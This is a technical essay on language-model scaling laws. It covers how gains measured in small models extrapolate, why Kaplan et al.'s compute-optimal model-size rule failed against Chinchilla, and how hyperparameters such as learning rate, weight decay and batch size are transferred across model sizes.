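Microsoft's law can also be used to convert the error in the best forecasts into compute. At roughly the scale of its largest run, an error of 0.3 per cent in loss corresponds to about 13 per cent of compute. That is excellent accuracy for forecasting one recipe, but a developer who forecast two recipes separately and subtracted one loss from the other could miss a compute gain of 5 or 10 per cent. The subtraction is more accurate if the two forecasts share errors, for example because both curves bend in the same way at large scale.

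### When the exponents differ

If the irreducible losses are equal but the exponents are not, compute no longer cancels:

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{a_A}{a_B}\right)^{1/\alpha_A} C^{\,\alpha_B/\alpha_A-1}$$

The gain now changes as a power of compute. It grows if the new recipe has the larger exponent and shrinks if it has the smaller one. To find where the curves cross, set $a_A C^{-\alpha_A}$ equal to $a_B C^{-\alpha_B}$ and solve for compute:

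$$C^* = \left(\frac{a_A}{a_B}\right)^{1/(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)}$$

Often it is more useful to know how far the crossing lies beyond the test. If there is no irreducible loss and the new recipe's loss is lower by a fraction $g$ at compute $C_0$, then

$$\frac{C^*}{C_0} = (1-g)^{-1/(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)}$$

Take a new recipe whose loss is 2 per cent lower in the test. The old recipe's exponent is 0.050, and the new one's may be slightly smaller, the same or slightly larger. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain in each case:

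| Compute relative to the test | New exponent 0.048 | New exponent 0.050 | New exponent 0.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.50 | 1.97 |
| 24,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 2.60 |

If the new recipe has an exponent of 0.048, its gain vanishes after about 24,000 times more compute, and beyond that it is worse than the old recipe. If the exponent is 0.052, the test badly understates the new recipe's value at larger scale.

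A difference of 0.002 in the exponent is hard to detect. Over a hundredfold range of compute, it changes the ratio of the two losses by just 0.9 per cent, or about 0.03 nats at a loss of 3, which is not much more than the variation between seeds. Kaplan and colleagues got a compute exponent of 0.050 from a direct fit and 0.054 when they derived it from their law for model size and training steps. They called the agreement excellent, which is fair for describing one recipe, but the gap of 0.004 is twice the difference that erases the gain in the example. Errors in the fitted curves can therefore matter as much as real differences between recipes.

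Some changes do alter the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), an altered Transformer has an exponent of 0.1168, compared with 0.1113 for the standard one. By the formula above, this difference raises the gain by about 12 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, but that the gains from most of the later changes they tested stayed roughly constant.

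### When the irreducible losses differ

At very large scale both power terms approach zero, so the difference in loss approaches $E_A - E_B$. The recipe with the lower irreducible loss must eventually have the lower loss, however far behind it starts. In principle, its loss could fall below the other recipe's irreducible loss, which the other recipe could not match at any scale.

A small difference in irreducible loss can go unnoticed over a wide range of compute. In an invented example, a change to Microsoft's recipe cuts the coefficient 0.428 by 5 per cent but raises the irreducible loss from 0.696 to 0.701. The compute-equivalent gain is 1.30 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.25 at 10²². Anyone with a ladder covering that range would probably call the gain constant and attribute the decline to noise. But the gain falls to 1.14 by 10²⁴ operations, and at about 3.7 × 10²⁵ it reaches 1, where the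 change no longer helps.

In theory, two recipes tested on the same text should have the same floor, because the irreducible loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, which doesn't depend on the optimizer or the number of layers. Kaplan et al. illustrated this with a thought experiment in which someone appends random tokens to every passage. No model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount.

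But the $E$ in a fitted law is only the level at which the curve seems to flatten. A context that is too short, or training data that lacks material found in the test set, could cause errors that more scale would not remove, and the fitted $E$ would include these errors along with the truly irreducible loss. The assumption that a change leaves $E$ the same is therefore easier to defend for a new optimizer than for a new dataset.

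### What the inference needs

The assumption that a gain in a small test will hold at full size rests on five premises. Kaplan et al. provide much stronger evidence for some of these premises than for others.

- Each recipe follows a regular law. Here the 2020 evidence is strong, at least for Transformers on one dataset. Kaplan and colleagues also tried other functions, such as logarithms, and found that power laws fitted much better. Bu and colleagues have since found regular laws for many more recipes.
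- The two laws have the same exponent and irreducible loss, or the developer has measured how they differ. The 2020 paper offers little here. The experiments on network shape show that those changes have small effects, and the nearly parallel curves on other kinds of text come from models with the same training data. The authors did not fit separate compute laws to two optimizers or two training sets.
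- The developer has tuned both recipes comparably well. Otherwise the gap between the curves combines the effect of the change with the effect of poor settings. Kaplan and colleagues tuned learning rates but suspected that they had missed other hyperparameters. A smooth curve is no reassurance, because Bu and colleagues trained the same series of models with four different combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the loss curves collapsed for the bad combinations as well as for the best one.
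- Loss stands in for the outcome that the developer wants. Kaplan et al. left it open whether lower loss would translate into better performance on language tasks. Even the choice of test text can matter. The alternative arrangement of experts that Microsoft AI tested had a gain of 0.99 on general knowledge and 1.06 on mathematics, counted in operations, although differences this small may be partly noise.
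- Nothing changes the regime between the two scales. Kaplan and colleagues had a small example in their own data: a visible lump where the best models went from one layer to two. They left the one-layer models out of the fit. They also expected their laws to break down at large scale.

A developer can change the regime without meaning to. Microsoft AI ran most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000. If an intervention mainly helps models that have seen relatively little data, these tests would overstate its value. Reflection AI found a similar problem with repeated text. Beam went through some of its sources several times, but a small model on a short run would see only fresh text from them. The engineers therefore cut the data available to each small model so that it repeated every source about as often as Beam would.

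Predicting whether a change will help at the target scale requires weaker assumptions than predicting how much it will help. The exponents with and without the change can differ, as long as the curves do not cross before the target. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 10 per cent in the test, but its exponent is 0.048 rather than the baseline's 0.050. The curves then cross at almost 10²³ times the test's compute, far beyond any model anyone will train. Small experiments should therefore be quite good at identifying very large improvements, even when their estimates of the size are wrong. Most changes that a developer considers have much smaller effects, and for those a slight difference in exponents can reverse the ranking.

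### Can small models alone establish the effect of a change?

König and colleagues argue that a controlled comparison of small models cannot establish what a change does to large ones, because they define an effect relative to one recipe, including the size of its model. Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat the comparison until chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. But repetition does not establish external validity, which here means that the effect in the small recipe is also the effect in the large one.

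In its formal version the requirement is very strict. It says that a proxy is externally valid if the effect on the outcome is equal at both scales:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi')$$

Here $\psi$ is the target recipe, $\psi'$ the proxy recipe, $a$ the change and $y$ the outcome. If $y$ is loss, this equality fails even in the ideal case of two parallel power laws. A new recipe that always cuts loss by 2 per cent lowers a loss of 3 nats by 0.06 and a loss of 2 nats by 0.04. The effect in nats shrinks by a third, while the compute-equivalent gain is 1.50 in both cases. A developer only needs to be able to predict from small runs how the effect changes, a possibility König and colleagues discuss.

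Their main point holds despite this objection. Any set of small runs is compatible with curves that stay parallel up to the largest proxy and separate just beyond it. Small runs of a single recipe likewise can't rule out a departure from the forecast at larger scale, yet König and colleagues accept that such forecasts have often worked. Small runs became trustworthy there only after developers repeatedly trained the larger model and found the loss about where the law had predicted.

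So developers can still use proxies under this argument, but someone has to train larger models at some point. That need not be the same developer, and it need not happen for every change. König and colleagues also allow for other support, including theory and a research literature that gradually establishes which extrapolations work.

Testing a change's effect at larger scale takes a pair of larger models, one trained with the change and one without. When Beam reached its predicted loss, this confirmed the forecast for the final recipe but not the benefit of any particular change. A developer could adopt a worthless change, forecast the new recipe's loss perfectly and never find out that the change didn't help.

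The pair can be smaller than full size. On a ladder like Beam's, two runs at 6 billion active parameters would together take about 13 per cent of the compute of the full run. For the change with a 2 per cent lower loss and an old exponent of 0.050, the gain measured at 300 million active parameters would disappear by full size if the new exponent were about 0.048. If the gain were measured at 6 billion, the new exponent would have to be as low as about 0.043, a much bigger difference that a ladder would be more likely to reveal.

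This calculation assumes that both laws stay smooth, so it cannot predict an instability that appears only in the largest models or an ability that is absent below a certain size. König and colleagues are right about such outcomes, because there is nothing to measure in proxies below the threshold.

Each pair of runs at that size takes 13 per cent of the compute of a full run, so testing dozens of changes separately is impractical. Reflection AI periodically combined many proposed changes, trained the next-largest model on the ladder and adopted the result as its new baseline if the projection held. A combined test can reveal that changes interfere with one another, and the effect can be large. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes they had tested, the total was 21.7 over an LSTM, but a model with all the changes together had a gain of only 7.9. A combined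 test still does not show which changes helped, and a harmful one can pass if the others make up for it.

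## Why did Kaplan et al.'s advice on model size fail at larger scale?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute, $C$, has to divide it between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues inferred from their small models that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.27}$. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that both should grow roughly as $C^{0.5}$.

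The fairly small difference between the exponents has a larger effect as compute grows. With 1,000 times more compute, the 2020 rule makes the model about 155 times larger and the training data 6.5 times larger, while the 2022 rule makes both about 32 times larger. The number of tokens per parameter therefore falls by a factor of 24 under the 2020 rule and stays the same under the 2022 rule.

Developers had meanwhile used most of their extra compute to make models larger. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG were each trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, or between 0.5 and 1.7 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model as large as Gopher needed 5.9 trillion tokens. Several teams have since worked out how experiments on small models led to the wrong rule.

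### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size four times, with runs whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they looked up which run had the lowest loss at that point, then fitted a power law to the sizes of the winners. The exponent for model size was 0.50.
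- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. If the model is too small it lacks capacity, and if it is too large the budget runs out before it has seen enough text, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. The exponent was 0.49.
- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

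$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As in the 2020 joint law, the two terms stand for limited model size and limited data, but here they simply add up. Minimizing the total for a fixed $C = 6ND$ gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

so model and data should grow equally if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. The fitted values gave an exponent of 0.46.

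### Chinchilla against Gopher

These methods gave 40 to 70 billion parameters as the best size for the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared it with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

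The formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the formula's constants. With the corrected values, limited data added 0.13 nats to Gopher's loss, while limited size added only 0.05. For Chinchilla, each added about 0.08 nats, and the total loss was 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, though, because Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a more precise stored copy of its weights, and a slightly different tokenizer and data mixture. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested a model with 680 million parameters, the optimizer and precision changes alone clearly lowered the loss.

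A smaller experiment in the same paper is better controlled. At 10²¹ operations, the 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of roughly these two sizes with the same batch size, learning rate and depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller one performed better.

At that budget the two recommendations differ by a factor of only 1.6. Extrapolated with their own exponents to Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, they give about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters, a factor of seven apart. Extrapolated downwards, they agree at about 10²⁰ operations, so a developer working near that scale would have seen little practical difference between a good rule and a bad one. But the two runs that exposed the error together used less than half a per cent of Gopher's compute.

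### Leaving out the embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song show how much this matters in small models. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, the parameters in its layers increase with the cube of its width, but the embedding table increases only in proportion to the width. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the models in the Chinchilla study:

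$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{layers}} + 47{,}491\,N_{\text{layers}}^{1/3}$$

| Parameters in the layers | Embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% |
| 100 billion | 220 million | 0.2% |

When the parameters in a model's layers grow 1,000-fold, from 1 million to 1 billion, the whole model grows only 182-fold. Counting only the layers therefore exaggerates how fast the best size increases, especially among the smallest models.

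To check whether this could account for the 2020 exponent, Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's law to simulate training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan et al.'s range of sizes. They left embeddings out of the counts and fitted a power law to the best model size for each compute budget. The exponent was 0.74 with Chinchilla's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan et al.'s 0.73. On log-log axes, the true relation in these simulations is a curve whose slope falls from about 0.76 among tiny models to 0.51 among very large ones, but a straight line, which represents a power law, fits it well over a limited range.

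They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The omission also distorts the law for loss. In Chinchilla's formula, loss above the irreducible level falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the constants. When Pearce and Song simulated the formula at small model sizes, without counting embeddings or including a term for irreducible loss, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Kaplan and colleagues' direct fit had given 0.057.

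### Warmup and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the error by experiment and then removed its causes one at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, and began with Kaplan et al.'s batch size, learning rate schedule and way of counting. Their target was the raw 2020 exponent of 0.88, before the correction for batch size that reduced it to 0.73. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text:

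| Procedure | Exponent for model size | R² of the fit | Best tokens per parameter, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan et al.'s, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

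On a second dataset, every exponent was within 0.03 of these.

The last layer turns the network's final list of numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan et al. left this layer out of their compute count, along with the embeddings. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but the last layer does a full multiplication for every token. Leaving it out omits about 90 per cent of the compute for Porian and colleagues' smallest models and about 10 per cent for their largest.

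**Warmup** is the opening stretch of a training run, in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters would reach its best stopping point after only 200 million tokens, about an eighth of the way through the warmup. Small models therefore had to train for much longer than would otherwise have been best to get past it. This made them seem to need a lot of data, and because larger models did not have the same problem, data seemed to become less important with scale. The same warmup would have been about a thousandth of Chinchilla's run. Porian and colleagues replaced it with a warmup of one token per parameter.

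**The optimizer settings** had a similar bias. Porian and colleagues started with a batch size of half a million tokens and a learning rate of 0.003, which were close to the best values for models with a few hundred million parameters but got steadily worse for smaller ones. At that batch size, the 10-million-parameter model would take fewer than 400 steps to get through its 200 million tokens. They found that a model with 5 million parameters did best with batches of about 40,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013. They also had to change $\beta_2$, which controls how far back the optimizer averages the size of past gradients, because the usual value worked poorly with small batches.

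Pearce and Song and Porian and colleagues agree more on the causes than on how much each one contributed. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the parameter count. In Porian and colleagues' sequence, the last layer, the warmup and the tuning each change the exponent by roughly 0.1 or a little more. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73, not the raw 0.88. Their models were also much smaller, so the embeddings mattered more. When causes overlap, the share attributed to each also depends on the order in which they are removed.

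The result in the final row of the table may be circular. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the ratio they then found. They thought this unlikely because the old settings had favoured long runs among small models, so retuning for long runs should gain little.

### Was learning rate decay to blame?

Hoffmann and colleagues instead attributed the failure to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan et al. had used a single schedule, in which the learning rate fell over about 130 billion tokens, and took losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short training look worse than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives a version of this account,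 attributing the error to extrapolation from early, unconverged stages of training.

Learning-rate decay lowers the loss substantially but has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and data. When Porian and colleagues matched the decay to each run's length, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached 0.50 without any decay. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, switching from one schedule per model to several raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49.

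The lack of learning-rate decay probably mattered little because it affected all the compared runs almost equally. At the budgets Porian and colleagues studied, the optimal training length never exceeded 10 billion tokens, and by then the long schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, that the schedule was at fault, is closer to the truth if "schedule" includes the warmup, but their evidence concerned only the decay.

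### Why the fit gave no warning

The R² column, which gives the share of the variation that each fitted line accounts for, is perhaps the most useful part of Porian and colleagues' results for anyone who relies on small models. The worst exponent in the table has the best R², 0.999. The points lay on a straight line because each error shrank smoothly as the models grew. This tilted the line without bending it much, so checking the fit more carefully within the range would not have helped.

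In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data and refitted the scaling law to see which kinds of error change its exponents. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding the same number to every count, which is a large change for a small model and a trivial one for a large model, gave values of the exponent $\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the number added. An error that is the same percentage at every scale therefore does little harm to an extrapolation, but an error whose percentage changes with scale can distort it.

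The corrections act like training changes whose benefit depends on scale. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets, but by very little at the largest. A team that had tested either change only on its smallest models would have greatly overestimated its benefit for large models. The benefit of learning rate decay, by contrast, grew with compute.

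The relation between compute and loss would not have revealed the problem either. The poor settings made small models' losses too high, and leaving out the last layer made their compute look too low. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, these errors nearly cancelled, so the flawed and corrected procedures produced almost the same loss curve, even though they led to very different advice on model size.

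Kaplan et al. could have got much closer to the right rule without training larger models if they had counted all the compute and adjusted the settings for each model size. Porian and colleagues' corrected experiment predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget to within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size. The experiment used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a three-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and tuning used slightly more than the experiment itself.

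### Does the Chinchilla rule hold up?

The finding that model size and training data should grow equally has held up under scrutiny, even though some of the work behind it contained mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered about 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The refit gave about 20 and raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, in line with the other two methods. The original margin of error, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

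Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2 per cent from those implied by the model dimensions it lists. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at about 20 whichever counts they used. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the formula fits the recovered data less well than more flexible methods do, but those methods roughly agree with it on how to split compute.

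The exact ratio is less certain than the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* refits the recovered runs with exponents fixed by theory and gets 60 ± 38 tokens per parameter. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that the fixed-budget method, which many developers have adopted, is biased because the valleys are not true parabolas and the sampled sizes are often off-centre. On the data Meta published for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent. They calculate that this would waste 6.5 per cent of the training compute. On Chinchilla's own data the waste was 37.9 per cent, or 12.5 per cent after they filtered out the unreliable points.

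Extrapolation remains the main weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the trend in the best model size curved slightly downwards at their highest compute budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. The choice of formula also affects the estimate. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) derives the best model size from a law that includes batch size, and finds that the result agrees with a Chinchilla-type fit only over a narrow range of compute.

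In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on two newer sets of runs. It fitted very well inside the range of the data, with an R² above 0.99, but on the runs furthest outside that range its average error was 5.2 per cent for one set and 2.5 per cent for the other. In the formula, the effects of model size and data are independent, whereas in these runs extra data helped larger models more. Kaplan et al.'s formula had allowed for such an interaction. Videau and colleagues restored it by adding the size and data terms, raising the sum to a power $k$, and then adding the irreducible loss. When $k$ is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The change cut the 5.2 per cent error to 0.7 per cent but barely affected the 2.5 per cent error. On the original Chinchilla measurements, $k$ was close to 1 and the new formula did no better than the old one.

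When fitted to the set of runs used to compare their advice, the two formulas recommended tokens-per-parameter ratios that differed by a factor of about ten at only ten times the compute of the largest run. The new formula implied that the best ratio falls as compute grows when fitted to this set, but that it rises when fitted to the other set.

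## How must small models be tuned and fitted for a comparison to carry over?

Suppose the team with the new optimizer tests it on a small model at the learning rate that suits Adam, and it does worse than Adam. The optimizer may be worse, or the learning rate may be wrong for it. The same uncertainty arises at full size, because settings that worked on a small model can make a large model's training diverge, meaning the loss rises sharply instead of falling. A fair comparison needs good settings for both options at every size, including the target size, where tuning is too expensive.

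### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Consider one unit in a layer of width $n$. Its output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Before training, the weights are random, so the positive and negative terms in $y$ largely cancel. Standard practice is to give each weight a variance of $1/n$, which keeps $y$ about the same size at any width.

A training step has a different effect. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, in a direction that depends on the inputs. The changes to the $n$ terms therefore tend to have the same sign, and they add up:

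$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i| \propto \eta n$$

A learning rate that suits a width of 256 thus moves the output 16 times too far at a width of 4,096.

If the learning rate were divided by 16 for the whole network, the wide model's embeddings would hardly learn. The embedding table doesn't need the reduction because each token looks up its own row, so there is no sum over $n$ inputs and the effect of a step does not grow with width.

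Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, therefore scale each part of the network separately. Their scheme is called maximal update parametrization, or µP. For Adam, its main rules are:

| Part of the network | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | same at every width | same at every width |
| Hidden layers | proportional to $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n$ |
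| Output layer | proportional to $1/n^2$ | proportional to $1/n$ |

The standard rules initialize the output layer's weights with variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, and use one learning rate for every layer. Under µP, a training step should change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. A developer can then search for the best learning rate on a narrow model and use µP's rules to convert it for a wide one.

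In small image-classification networks with the standard rules, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, while under µP it stayed the same. Yang and colleagues also tested a translation model. Training diverged when they copied settings from a quarter-width version under the standard rules. With µP, searching for settings on the quarter-width version usually gave better results than searching at full width with the same compute.

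In its largest test, "Tensor Programs V" searched for good settings on a proxy with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a width of 4,096. The search took 7 per cent of the larger model's pretraining compute. The larger model reached a loss of 1.98 nats, against 2.03 for a second model trained for the paper with the original GPT-3 settings. Under the 2020 compute law, the same improvement without the new settings would take about 65 per cent more compute.

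The comparison model mistakenly used a different type of attention and also ran at lower numerical precision, so the test does not isolate the benefit of tuning. But if even half of the difference came from the settings, poor tuning could easily hide an intervention's effect or be mistaken for one.

Yang and colleagues observed that if a narrow model behaved just like a wide one, nobody would need to train the wide one. The best settings must therefore stabilize at modest widths while the loss keeps improving, and they could not explain why this happens. This makes it possible to copy settings from narrow models to wide ones, but it does not show whether the gap in loss between two training recipes also stabilizes early.

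### Weight decay, batch size and training length

The theory behind µP covers only width. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that settings usually carried over across depth, batch size and training length too, if the proxy was not too small. They suggested a width of at least 256 and at least 5,000 training steps. They left out weight decay, on the grounds that the right amount depends on the data as well as the model.

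Weight decay turned out to matter a great deal. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, found that with the usual form of weight decay, the best learning rate for the smallest model was not the best for larger ones. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, offer an explanation. Training steps make the weights grow, and weight decay shrinks them. Once the two balance, each step changes the weights by a fraction that depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$:

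$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert} \propto \sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

µP lowers $\eta$ as the model gets wider. If $\lambda$ stays the same, wide models take smaller relative steps throughout training. If the developer raises $\lambda$ by the same factor, the relative steps stay the same size. In tests on Llama-type models with up to 1 billion parameters, only the second approach let the best learning rate carry over well.

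This conflicts with the reasoning behind µP, which calls for smaller relative steps in wider models. Kosson and colleagues measured how strongly the changes in a layer's weights line up with its inputs, and found that the pattern µP assumes holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, models of different widths need relative steps of about the same size. µP therefore works mainly as an extra warmup for wide models, and a longer explicit warmup could largely replace it. Scaling weight decay this way is only a partial fix. When Lingle used a form of weight decay that does not depend on the learning rate, the best combination of learning rate and weight decay carried over, but at one fixed value of weight decay the best learning rate still changed.

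Batch size and training length need rules of their own. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extended µP with a rule for both, alongside one that reduces each layer's contribution as the network gets deeper. For batch size $B$ and $D$ training tokens,

$$\eta \propto \sqrt{\frac{B}{D}}$$

and weight decay follows the same formula. With a fixed batch size, a run on 100 times as many tokens needs a tenth of the learning rate.

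When Mlodozeniec and colleagues left out this adjustment for training length, their fitted scaling law levelled off at a higher loss. A tuning mistake can therefore raise the fitted irreducible loss, and a developer might wrongly blame the architecture. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared 4,842 learning rate schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one, so a developer cannot treat a well-tuned short run as the start of a well-tuned long run.

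These rules have had mixed success at larger scale. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared an extended version of µP, including the rule for training length, with a more direct method. They tried several learning rates on models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the best ones:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$$

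Under the fitted rule, doubling the model size lowers the best learning rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 per cent. A comparison of this rule with µP used models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The models with the fitted learning rate scored clearly higher on two sets of exam questions throughout training. The comparison covers one architecture, and the two methods also set the initial weights differently, but the result is a reason not to rely on µP far beyond the range in which a developer has checked it.

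The same two teams also seem to disagree about whether different parts of a network need separate tuning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that at 50 million parameters, a model with one shared set of hyperparameters had to train 2.3 times as long to match one with separately tuned parts. Zhou and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for four parts of their models and gained almost nothing. Scale may explain much of the difference, because when Mlodozeniec and colleagues moved their settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and several hundred times the compute, the advantage fell to about 1.3 times. They were not sure whether it fell because the settings transferred imperfectly or because of size itself. Their result is an example of a scale-dependent gain, since the benefit survived but a developer who expected the factor of 2.3 to hold would have greatly overestimated it.

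Theory does not yet fully explain these rules. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) describes longer training as a major challenge for hyperparameter transfer, but studies it in networks far simpler than a Transformer.

### Failures that appear only in large models

Some large models diverge during training at settings that work for small ones. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that they could often reproduce the same failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

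One such failure involves the attention heads, which score how relevant each earlier token is and turn the scores into weights that add up to one. If the scores grow too large, almost all the weight goes to a single token and training breaks down. Researchers had seen this problem in a 22-billion-parameter image model and fixed it with qk-layernorm, which normalizes the vectors used to compute the scores. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced both the problem and the fix in much smaller models. With qk-layernorm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, roughly a thousand times the rate given by Kaplan et al.'s rule of thumb.

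They also predicted a training failure in a larger model. In their smaller models, every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to this score's growth with model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters and no qk-layernorm would cross the threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the prediction.

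A similar trend revealed a problem with one of Adam's default settings. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in the largest models they were about as small as $10^{-8}$, the constant Adam adds by default to avoid dividing by zero. At that point the constant makes the updates too small. Lowering it to $10^{-15}$ reduced the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

These results partly answer König and colleagues' objection that small models cannot reveal an instability that appears only at large scale. A developer can look for such an instability in small models by raising the learning rate and tracking attention scores and gradients as well as the loss. But Wortsman and colleagues studied gradual divergence and left out sudden spikes in the loss.

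Their work also shows that comparing options only at their best learning rates can miss a change's value. A change like qk-layernorm may do little for a small model that is already stable, yet make it possible to train a large one. To see that benefit, a developer has to plot loss against learning rate for each option and check how the curves change with model size.

### How many settings should one try?

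Lourie and colleagues argue that small models have a bad reputation mainly because hardly anyone tunes them thoroughly. They trained Llama-type models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a Chinchilla-type law to the best losses, and tested its predictions on models with 268 million parameters. At each size, they tried random combinations of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size, warmup and weight decay.

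| Combinations tried at each size | Result of the fit |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible scaling law |
| 16 | too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | a clear law, but weak predictions for larger models |
| 256 | an accurate law |

Letting the learning rate decay before measuring the loss cut the squared error on the largest models by 98 per cent. Choosing the best settings separately for each amount of training data halved the squared error. The method of counting parameters mattered less, since all six methods produced reasonable laws for loss, although miscounting had misled Kaplan et al. about the best model size.

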